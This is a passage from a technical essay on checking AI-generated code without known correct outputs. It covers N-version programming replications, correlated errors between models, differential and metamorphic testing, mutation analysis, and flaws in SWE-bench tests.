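The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. One program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times the rate expected if failures were independent. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed models of this kind and concluded that extra versions improve reliability somewhat. The gain is hard to establish because it varies with how dependent the failures are in each case.

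Programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four of the students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but at the program's limited precision it gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The mistake made each of the four programs fail on 71 to 206 inputs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Comparing two of these programs would have exposed the mistake, even though both contained it.

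Knight and Leveson reported in a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that many of the faults that made programs fail on the same inputs looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs.

### The same specification, forty years later

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification, word for word, to coding agents built on 23 models, and asked each agent for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200-test screen. Twenty-seven of those programs never failed on a million random inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469.

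Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. This excess looks milder than the one in 1986, but the worst program alone accounts for about three-quarters of the expected number. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with 2.70 expected.

Most of the failures came from two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many agents used the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2, but the circumcircle has a radius of 4.25. If the permitted radius is 3, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

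A rarer failure came from the rule for comparing numbers with limited precision. The specification allowed either of two equivalent ways to measure an angle, and the rule could give different answers for the two in borderline cases.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle problem better than the circle problem. Whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question, but the agents used the wrong geometry to answer it. Knight and Leveson also judged that none of the shared faults in their 1986 study came from ambiguity. A more carefully written request should prevent shared misreadings but may not prevent shared mathematical errors.

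Programs still shared mistakes when they were written in different languages or by different agents. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting on all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. These means make the improvement look larger than it is, because the worst program alone adds 218 to the single-program mean. The share with no failures still rose, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

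Almost all the failures that survived voting seem to come from one shared mistake, presumably the circle error. The published counts are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 contain at least two of these programs, so the wrong answer would win the vote on those inputs. The average over all groups would then be 5,406 × 419 ÷ 17,296, or 130.96 failures, almost exactly the reported mean.

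The same counts show how well comparison would work as a substitute oracle. Suppose a developer has one of the 18 faulty programs and compares it with one chosen at random from the other 47. Seventeen of those share the fault, so the comparison can expose it 64% of the time. Comparing it with two programs raises the chance to 87%.

The developer would also need enough inputs. About 419 in a million trigger the fault, so 200 random tests would have about an 8% chance of triggering it. With 10,000 tests, the chance would be over 98%. Running that many is practical because nobody has to supply the expected outputs.

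### Failing together or giving the same wrong answer

Both experiments counted the inputs on which several programs failed, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. Mark Joseph, a critic of the 1986 experiment, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it can't produce an answer when one is needed. That is surely right for a flight control system, but Joseph's distinction matters to someone looking for bugs, because different wrong outputs still produce a warning.

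The totals of 1,255 and 429 may therefore overstate how many errors comparing outputs would miss. In the replication, though, many of the wrong outputs probably matched, because each condition is either true or false, so two programs that get the same condition wrong give the same wrong value.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, directly measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, but on multiple-choice questions instead of code. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On a larger set with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

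Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A second model from another company may therefore not give a developer an independent check on the first.

These percentages may not apply to code. A multiple-choice question gives every model the same few wrong answers to choose from, and models are likelier to pick some than others. A program that returns a long list can be wrong in far more ways, but one that returns True or False has only one possible wrong output for each input.

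Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, using the grader's own answers as the key. The graders scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, because they marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake. A reference program written by a model would likewise pass code that shares its mistakes.

### Does mixing models help?

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of programs than the missile experiments. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the rest tended to fail on the same inputs. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected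 by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8%.

Programs from different models were less alike in their failures than programs from the same model. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers then compared the reliability gained from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have brought:

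| Programs voting | Share of the possible gain, same model | Share of the possible gain, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Mixing models helps, but it achieves less than half of the possible gain, and using five programs instead of three does not make up the rest. Across all combinations, the chance of solving a problem completely rose only from 88% with one program to 91% with five.

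No mixture did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS was fully correct on 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, while its best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. Similarly, in the missile replication, none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screen ever failed. But the researchers used an oracle to identify these models as the best, and a developer without one may not know which model is best for a new task.

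Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. For one problem about the layout of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring where the values were. The researchers call this an "illusion of diversity". The term is reasonable for voting, since a majority may still be wrong, but the different failure patterns do help with finding errors. If one program fails a test that another passes, comparing their outputs on that test will reveal the error.

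Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues, who measured something different, found that accurate models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs fail on the same tests, and many of their comparisons paired a strong model with a weak one. Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers match. Both findings could be true if strong models seldom fail on the same inputs as weak ones but tend to give the same wrong answer when they do. Neither study shows how similar the errors of two leading models would be on code.

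Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, used differences between models as an uncertainty signal. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B, each write six programs per problem for easy problems from LiveCodeBench. When at least three of a model's six programs were wrong, five or more shared the same wrong behaviour on 49% of problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. When three of the six programs came from each model, this happened on only 6% of such problems.

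Their score, *ensemble semantic entropy*, pools the programs from several models, groups them by behaviour and computes the entropy over the groups. It has two parts:

```
ensemble semantic entropy = average entropy within each model
                          + disagreement between the models
```

Suppose all of one model's programs share one wrong behaviour, and all of a second model's programs share a different one. Each model has an entropy of zero and looks certain on its own. When the programs are pooled, they form two equal groups, so the entropy is 0.69, all of it from the disagreement between the models. If both models had made the same mistake, the pooled entropy would be zero.

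Wei and colleagues tested the score on selective acceptance, using 12 programs per problem either from one model or split evenly between two. They set the threshold so that 5% of the failures would get through, then counted how many correct programs were accepted:

| Main model | Partner | Correct programs accepted, main model only | Correct programs accepted, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% |
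| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% | 60% |

These are large gains for the same number of programs, but the comparison is not quite fair. Half of the pooled programs come from the partner, so the program accepted or rejected can also be the partner's. Some of the gain could therefore come from the different set of programs rather than from a better warning signal.

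The correlations between uncertainty and correctness raise the same doubt. For Qwen3-8B, adding GLM4-9B strengthened the correlation from −0.674 to −0.740, but GLM4-9B alone reached −0.737. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with the smaller gpt-oss-20B made no difference. The drop from 49% and 31% to 6% is better evidence that mixing helps, because it shows directly that these two models seldom make the same mistakes.

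### When a trusted version already exists

Much programming work changes existing code, so the older version can often serve as the second program. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how engineers at Google use the method this way, running two versions of a program on the same input. This comparison is especially useful when a model rewrites old code to make it faster or translates it into another language, because the outputs should stay the same.

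Suppose a company has long used a list program that compares every number with every other. It gives the right answers but needs about 50 million comparisons for a list of 10,000 numbers, so someone asks a model for a faster version. The model writes ten programs, which all compare only neighbours. Their incoherence is zero, and their token probabilities and stated confidence could be high. But the old program would disagree with them on about one in 18 of the short random lists described earlier.

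Uncertainty signals can flag a mistake only if the model is measurably uncertain. Comparing the code's outputs with those of an old program written by people can expose a mistake that the model makes confidently every time, because the old program's errors have a different origin. When the outputs differ, a reviewer also has an input and two outputs to check against the request, which a risk score alone doesn't provide.

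A human-written reference for a new task has the same advantages, but someone has to write it. It can be slow and simple, like the program that compares every pair of numbers. Its author could still misread the request in the same way as the model, as the two programs with `<=` show. The 1986 experiment also suggests that people working separately often write programs that fail on the same hard inputs.

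Comparing new code with an old version has limits too. McKeeman points out that comparing an old compiler with its replacement flags every result that differs, even if the new one is correct. A reviewer then has to separate intended differences, such as bug fixes, from the rest, which is easier when the request specifies exactly what should change. The comparison will also miss a bug that a model copies while translating the code, because both versions will give the same wrong output.

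McKeeman reports that developers who already had a backlog of bugs disliked getting more from an automatic tool, and often replied that no customer would do what the test did. McKeeman therefore recommends differential testing mainly for software with few known errors, where each difference is rare enough to deserve a person's attention. New features pose a more basic problem, because the old version has no output to compare with the new feature's.

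## Metamorphic relations: checking outputs against each other

A new feature has no older version to compare against, but a tester can still check its outputs against each other. In *metamorphic testing*, the tester runs the program on an input and on a changed version of that input, then checks whether the two outputs satisfy a rule about how they must relate, called a *metamorphic relation*. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998, and Meta, NASA and Google have since used it.

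Few people know the sine of 1.2 offhand, but sin(*x*) equals sin(π − *x*) for every *x*. A program that computes sines should therefore return the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2, apart from rounding. Once someone has thought of this relation, a computer can check it on millions of generated inputs without any expected outputs.

### Reordering the list

In the list task, the order of the numbers doesn't matter. If two of them are closer together than the threshold, they still are after someone shuffles the list, so reordering must not change the answer. The faulty program that compares only neighbours breaks this relation. With a threshold of 0.3, it gives:

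```
original input     1.0, 5.0, 1.1   →  False
reordered input    1.0, 1.1, 5.0   →  True
relation           both answers must be the same
```

The two answers can't both be right, so the program has a fault. The tester doesn't need to know that the right answer is True.

Reversing a list leaves every number with the same neighbours, so a tester who only reversed lists would never expose this fault. For lists of three random numbers between 0 and 10, checking each list against one random shuffle exposes the fault about one time in 14, and checking all six orders exposes it about one time in six. Comparing the program's outputs with those of a correct program would expose the fault on only about one such list in 18. Shuffling exposes it more often because it can do so even on a list that the program gets right, as long as the program gets the shuffled version wrong.

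### What a broken relation proves

A relation is valid if every correct program satisfies it. When a program breaks a valid relation, at least one of the outputs is wrong, although the tester may not know which. This is true regardless of how the program was written or how sure the model was. Even if every program a model writes for the list task compares only neighbours, reordering the list exposes the fault in each program without comparing it to the others.

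A high uncertainty score, by contrast, means that programs with similar scores are often wrong, though the program under review may still be correct. A broken relation is evidence about that particular program, and it gives the developer two inputs to rerun while looking for the fault.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence. A program that always returns False gives the same answer for every order of every list. So does a program that subtracts the smallest number from the largest and returns True only if the result is below the threshold. A different relation exposes the second program's fault. Adding another number to the list should never change the answer from True to False, because the close pair is still there, but this program returns True for [1.0, 1.1] and False for [1.0, 1.1, 5.0].

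The table shows how three relations fare against these faults and against the program that sorts the list but uses `<=` instead of `<`:

| Relation | Compares only neighbours | Compares largest and smallest | Uses `<=` | Always returns False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering keeps the answer | Broken | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Adding a number never turns True into False | Broken | Broken | Holds | Holds |
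| Raising the threshold never turns True into False | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The `<=` program is wrong only when the smallest gap exactly equals the threshold, and none of these relations singles out that case. A rule about a single output does expose the error. With a threshold of 0, the answer must be False because no two numbers are less than 0 apart, but the `<=` program returns True for any list that contains a duplicate. To think of that rule, a tester has to consider what "closer than" means at the boundary, which the program's author got wrong.

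### Where relations come from

People seldom write tests of this kind. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-Coupler*, cite an earlier finding that such tests make up about 1% of test cases and appear in only 20% of projects. Finding a relation takes knowledge of the task, and a plausible relation can be invalid. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in which relations that are too weak miss failures and relations that are too strong raise false alarms.

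Even the list task has a relation that may be too strong, which is that adding 1 to every number should not change the answer. The exact gaps stay the same, but computers store most decimals only approximately, so the computed gaps can change. For the list 0.1, 0.4 and a threshold of 0.3, Python computes a gap slightly above 0.3, and a program that compares every pair returns False. For 1.1, 1.4 the computed gap is slightly below 0.3, and the program returns True. Whether this is a bug or a false alarm depends on whether the program's users care about such tiny differences.

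Language models can supply relations quickly, but someone still has to check whether they hold. The survey warns that automation may replace the shortage of relations with a "validity bottleneck". Three recent systems show how large this problem is.

The most cautious approach is to let models apply relations that people have already established. In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, Akhond and Uddin (2025) took relations from earlier research and had four models use them to turn existing tests into new ones. For example, one task is to replace each number in a list with the next palindrome and add up the results, so shuffling the list gives a new test with the same expected total. Depending on the model and benchmark, 75.5% to 93.1% of the new tests were correct. This was only a little better than the 72.1% to 89.5% for tests the same models wrote directly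 from the task description. They identified the incorrect tests by running them against a reference solution, which a developer without an oracle would not have.

Models can also propose metamorphic relations. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,475 proposals for ten software libraries and judged 77.3% of them suitable for testing. They then had the models add these relations to fuzzing programs, most of which normally check only for crashes.

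One relation required a reader for YAML, a text format often used for configuration files, to produce the same result after someone added spaces, tabs and blank lines to the end of a file. Two researchers experienced in metamorphic testing accepted the relation, and the resulting program passed an automatic screen for excessive failures. In three hours of fuzzing, it reported 141 failures, all of them the same false alarm. Some YAML text blocks run to the end of the file, and if the last line has no line break, the added spaces become part of the text. ChatGPT suggested applying the relation only to files that end with a line break, but the revised version still reported 162 failures, including false alarms. Because failures of this kind of check can be false alarms, the 1,466 distinct ones that the fuzzing programs produced across the ten libraries are not a count of bugs.

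Xu and colleagues give the model a more specific starting point. Their tool, MR-Coupler, looks for pairs of functions that seem related because they have similar names, handle the same types of data, call the same code or share stored values. In one example, one function encrypts text and the other decrypts it. Decrypting an encrypted text with the same key must return the original. Checking this relation exposes a bug in which the encrypting function ignores the key it receives and uses a default key instead.

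With the best of four models, MR-Coupler produced at least one valid test for 98 of 100 functions. Of the tests that ran, 5.5% were false alarms, meaning they failed on the latest version of the code, which the researchers assumed was correct. When the same model wrote tests without MR-Coupler, the rate was 10.8%. The researchers also checked 100 tests by hand and found 89 correct and 8 incorrect. The other 3 were too specialised for them to judge.

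MR-Coupler found 22 of 50 real bugs, while the same model without it found 7. However, human-written metamorphic tests had already exposed all 50 bugs, so each had a relation that could reveal it. Many bugs in AI-written code may have no such relation, or none that a model can find.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, most failing tests could be false alarms, because few tests expose bugs. On the 50 faulty functions, only 7.8% of the generated tests did. If one function in ten were faulty and these rates held, about 100 of every 1,000 tests would be for faulty functions, and about 8 of those would expose a bug. About 49 of the 1,000 would be false alarms, so only about one failing test in seven would reveal a real bug. To reduce false alarms, MR-Coupler compares how often a test passes on the original code and on copies with deliberate faults. Without this filter, the false-alarm rate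 was 9.4%, but the tests found 24 bugs instead of 22.

MR-Coupler also infers its relations from the code under test. This is a risk with AI-written code, because relations inferred from a faulty program may be consistent with the fault. Someone who reads the loop that compares only neighbours might conclude that reversing the list doesn't change the answer. That relation is valid, but it can't expose the fault. The relation about reordering comes more naturally from the request, which asks about "any two" numbers.

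### Relations with a proof

In some fields, mathematics can guarantee that a relation is valid. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, apply this to code that describes a planning problem, such as how to make deliveries at the lowest cost, and passes it to a solver. Each number in the request has a role, such as a limit, a requirement or a unit cost, and the role determines how the best result may change when the number changes. The simplest case is raising a limit from *b* to *b′*:

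```
F(b) = the set of plans that use at most b units

If b < b′, every plan in F(b) is also in F(b′).
So the lowest cost over F(b′) ≤ the lowest cost over F(b).
```

Raising the limit allows more plans and rules none out, so the lowest cost can't go up. If the solver returns a higher cost, the code doesn't describe the problem in the request. Another test sets every requirement to zero and checks that the cost is zero. Together, the tests take about 25 solver runs, each lasting milliseconds.

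Li and Hai ran their tests on 326 correct models of planning problems and got no false alarms. An earlier method flagged 54.9% of the same models. That method sets a number to an extreme value and raises an alarm if the best result changes by less than 5%, on the assumption that the code left out a limit. This can flag a correct model, because a limit may have no effect when the best plan doesn't come near it.

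The proven relations detected 56.1% of the main kinds of modelling error. They also detected 40.4% of the errors that left the best value unchanged, which comparing that value with the correct one would miss. Li and Hai also prove that the tests must miss some errors, including a mistake in a limit that doesn't affect the best plan in any variation tried. Tests that change only one quantity at a time must also miss a coefficient that is wrong by a constant factor, as happens when units are mixed up. Swapping all the numbers for two interchangeable products can reveal this error.

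The guarantee of no false alarms holds only if the tester has the right role for every number, but a language model has to read the roles from the request and can misread them. Li and Hai examined the flagged models whose best value matched the benchmark's answer and traced only 23.2% of the flags to real defects. Real defects should be rarer in this group than among models with the wrong value, so the figure probably understates the share of all flags that point to real defects. Another consistency check removed most of the false alarms caused by misread roles.

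### Rewording the request

Researchers also use metamorphic relations to test language models themselves. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that measure a model's robustness by making harmless edits to code, such as renaming a variable, and checking whether the model's output stays the same.

The largest study of false alarms in this kind of testing concerns ordinary language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models with tasks such as answering questions. The models broke the relations in 18% of the tests. The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults, so about 38% were false alarms. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as "around 60%" and abbreviates it as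 "FP", but it is the share of true positives.)

The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the text that went too far or not far enough. In one test, a deliberate misspelling turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile", so a different answer would not really be a fault. The relations also missed many errors. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three-quarters of those the relation still held, probably because the model gave a similarly wrong answer to the changed text.

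These rates don't carry over directly to relations on programs. Negating a number and checking that its square stays the same are both exact operations, so a false alarm there means the relation itself was wrong. Changes to ordinary language are less precise, which affects a hybrid method that rewords the request for a program.

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, had GPT-4 reword the description of each HumanEval task and write a program from each version. They kept the function's name, inputs and examples unchanged. They then ran all the programs on up to 20 generated inputs, and flagged the original program if more than half of the others differed from it on at least one input. GPT-4's original programs were wrong for 24 of the 164 tasks. The results depended on the number of rewordings:

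| Rewordings | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Flagged programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.3% | 6.5% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 8.6% | 60.0% |
| 7 | 75.0% | 11.4% | 52.9% |

With five rewordings, a developer would have had to check 30 programs to find 18 of the 24 wrong ones. Treated as a yes-or-no verdict, this gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Because only 24 programs were wrong, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%.

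Wang and Zhu present this as metamorphic testing, where the relation is that requests with the same meaning should lead to programs with the same behaviour. That relation applies to the model rather than to the program under review. If the model breaks it, at least one program may be wrong, but the faulty one could come from a reworded request. The method therefore needs a majority vote, and it still flags correct programs. Reordering an input list needs no vote, because both outputs come from the program under review.

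The method also misses a fault that all the versions share. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) points out the same weakness in comparing repeated samples. Reworded-request testing is therefore closer to an uncertainty signal. It measures disagreement between repeated attempts, with the wording as an extra source of variation.

That extra variation might help when a particular phrase causes the mistake. DeepSeek-Coder consistently listed even integers when asked for even digits, but it might have written a different program if asked for "even numbers from 0 to 9". But the 75% detection rate doesn't show how much the rewording contributed, because five more programs written from the original request would also have revealed some errors.

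Rewording can also make a request worse. Akhond and Uddin tested whether paraphrasing helps models write better code. They report a success rate of 54% for GPT-4o with paraphrasing alone, compared with 65% to 70% with the original descriptions. Combining paraphrases with other changes, such as breaking the task into steps, raised its success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points over the original descriptions. If a paraphrase leads the model to write a worse program, comparing that program with the original one may raise a false alarm when the original is correct.

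*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model's explanation of a bug fix. Its method questions the model about the explanation and looks for contradictions in the answers. Contradictions are "more likely" when the explanation is wrong, so they are a reason to check the explanation, but they don't prove that the fix is faulty.

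## Mutation analysis: testing the tests

Most code that reaches a reviewer comes with tests and usually passes them, but the tests can miss faults. The faulty list program from the first section, which compares each number only with its neighbour, passes every test that uses a sorted list. *Mutation analysis* is a way to find such gaps. A tester makes copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on all of them. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. If they all pass, they would miss the same fault in real code.

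The idea goes back to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). It relies on what they called the coupling effect, the tendency of tests that uncover simple errors to uncover complex ones too. A tester can therefore save work by planting only simple faults.

### Faults planted in the list program

This correct version of the list program compares every pair of numbers:

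```
def has_close_pair(numbers, threshold):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold:
                return True
    return False
```

Suppose it has up to four tests:

```
A   1.0, 2.0, 3.0   threshold 0.5   →  False
B   1.0, 1.1, 5.0   threshold 0.3   →  True
C   1.0, 1.5        threshold 0.5   →  False
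D   1.0, 5.0, 1.1   threshold 0.3   →  True
```

The table shows which of five mutants these tests detect:

| Change to the program | A and B | A, B and C | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares only neighbours | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Uses `<=` instead of `<` | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Leaves out `abs` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Also compares each number with itself | Detected | Detected | Detected |
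| Stops the outer loop one number early | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Mutation score | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Tests A, B and C all use sorted lists, so they miss the mutant that compares only neighbours. Tests A and B already run every line of the program, so their *coverage*, the share of lines that they run, is 100%, but they miss half of the faults.

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original, because the last number in the list has no later number to compare with. No test can detect an *equivalent mutant* like this one, so the score leaves it out:

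```
mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)
```

The method's main technical difficulty is identifying equivalent mutants. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) point out that a procedure that automatically generated tests to detect every non-equivalent mutant would also decide whether two programs are equivalent, which no procedure can do in general. In practice, tools use approximations or people inspect the mutants that no test detected.

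### A perfect score for a wrong program

A mutation score measures the tests, and a program can be wrong even if its tests score 100%. Budd and colleagues set out what else it takes to conclude that the program is right:

```
1. The program gives the right output on every test.
2. Either the program or some program close to it is correct.
3. Every close program that behaves differently from it
   gives a different output on at least one test.
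```

Suppose the correct program is a close program Q.
By 1, Q gives the same output as the program on every test.
By 3, Q must then behave the same on all inputs.
So the program is correct too.
```

Mutation analysis addresses only the third condition, and even there it relies on the coupling effect, because many of the close programs contain several changes at once. Budd and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the effect holds for decision tables, which are simple programs that match conditions to actions. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has over a million possible combinations of conditions, but at most 400 tests are needed to detect all its mutants, and those tests also detect every other faulty table of the same kind.

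The first condition requires an oracle. The second is the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which assumes that the program's author understood the task well and made at most small mistakes. A model that has misread a request may violate both conditions. Suppose it writes the faulty list program and then these tests:

```
1.0, 5.0, 1.1   threshold 0.3   →  False   (should be True)
5.0, 1.0, 1.1   threshold 0.3   →  True
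1.0, 1.5        threshold 0.5   →  False
```

The faulty program passes all three tests. The tests also detect four mutants of it: one that uses `<=`, one that leaves out `abs`, one that compares each number with itself and one that stops the loop a number early. The score on these mutants is 100%. The tests would also reject the correct program, which compares every pair, if it were included as a mutant, because it returns True for the first list.

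Mutation analysis can still make a human oracle's work easier. If the faulty program is tested only on sorted lists, the version that compares every pair will pass all the tests. A tool can then search for an input on which the two versions give different answers, such as 1.0, 5.0, 1.1, and ask a person which answer is right. Answering takes far less effort than reading the program, but the tool has to produce that mutant first, and swapping single operators would not turn one loop into two.

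The same approach can show whether a formal specification is too weak. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides specifications for fixes to real software and requires each one to reject versions of the code that still have the original bug. The specifications rejected all 1,709 such versions for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

### When the same system writes the code and the tests

Coding agents often write their own tests because a newly reported issue seldom comes with one. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 39 earlier sources, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that these tests can share the misreading that produced the patch. They describe an experiment with 449 tasks in which patches that passed generated tests were then checked with the benchmark's own evaluation, which the system had not seen. Among these patches, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of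 176 by GPT-4o (33.0%) failed the evaluation. The figures do not separate failures caused by a shared misreading from those caused by tests that covered too few cases.

Revising the patches in response to the generated tests made passing those tests weaker evidence that a patch was correct. The number of passing patches rose by 22 for each model, but more than half of that increase came from patches that failed the withheld evaluation (14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o). In a related experiment, the system could use the benchmark's own tests for the reported bug while it worked, and some patches passed those tests but broke other parts of the software.

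*SWEPatchTest* (2026) resembles mutation analysis but uses real patches instead of planted faults. It has 619 tasks and more than 82,000 patches, and a set of generated tests succeeds on a task only if it accepts all the sampled correct patches and rejects all the sampled wrong ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration succeeded on 9.21% of the tasks. The same configuration reproduced the reported bug on 59.29%, meaning that its tests failed before the reference fix and passed after it. Both figures would probably be higher on ordinary work, since Wu and colleagues excluded tasks on which the test generators they tried consistently reproduced the bug. The gap still shows that tests can reproduce a bug and yet accept wrong fixes or reject correct ones.

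### Wrong patches that pass benchmark tests

Tests written by people also let wrong patches through. SWE-bench and its successors take their tests from the change that fixed each issue. The developers wrote those tests to check one fix, not to judge every other possible attempt. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 AI-written patches that passed all of SWE-bench's tests and found incorrect fixes among them.

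The most widely cited figure, 7.8%, comes from Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They studied patches by three coding agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of 877 patches failed. The figure is a share of the patches that passed the benchmark, although the abstract describes it as a share of all patches.

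Those extra tests already existed, so 7.8% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all the wrong patches. Wang and colleagues also had a language model write tests to show where a patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and these showed a difference for 29.6% of the patches. In one issue, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. An agent's patch removed the check whenever the setting was off. SymPy then accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates, and no test in the benchmark tried one.

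A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue did not specify the behaviour. From the sample, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. Even professional developers disagree about such cases. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, five of them judged the same 189 patches and all agreed on only 118.

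*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutation analysis to strengthen the benchmark's tests. GPT-5 first wrote extra tests to cover more of the code around each fix. It then wrote mutants of the developers' fix that were wrong but still passed the original tests. When a mutant also passed the extra tests, GPT-5 wrote more tests to reject it. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the final tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

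Planting faults strengthened the tests more than extending coverage did. The first generated tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised the count to 198, and adding tests aimed at the planted faults raised it to 251.

Some of the rejected patches may be defensible. One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The new tests rejected 25 patches because the patches did not convert non-text passwords, such as numbers, to text. The developers' fix does this, but it is debatable whether the task included it. Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fixes, and they corrected those tests. Not counting any rejections from these 53 tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

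Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Because the audit selected hard tasks, this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI-assisted reviewers judged that tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

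In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, after adjustment for how often they rejected human-written changes. Their reasons included poor style as well as bugs, so this figure does not measure how often the code was wrong.

### Planting faults at Meta

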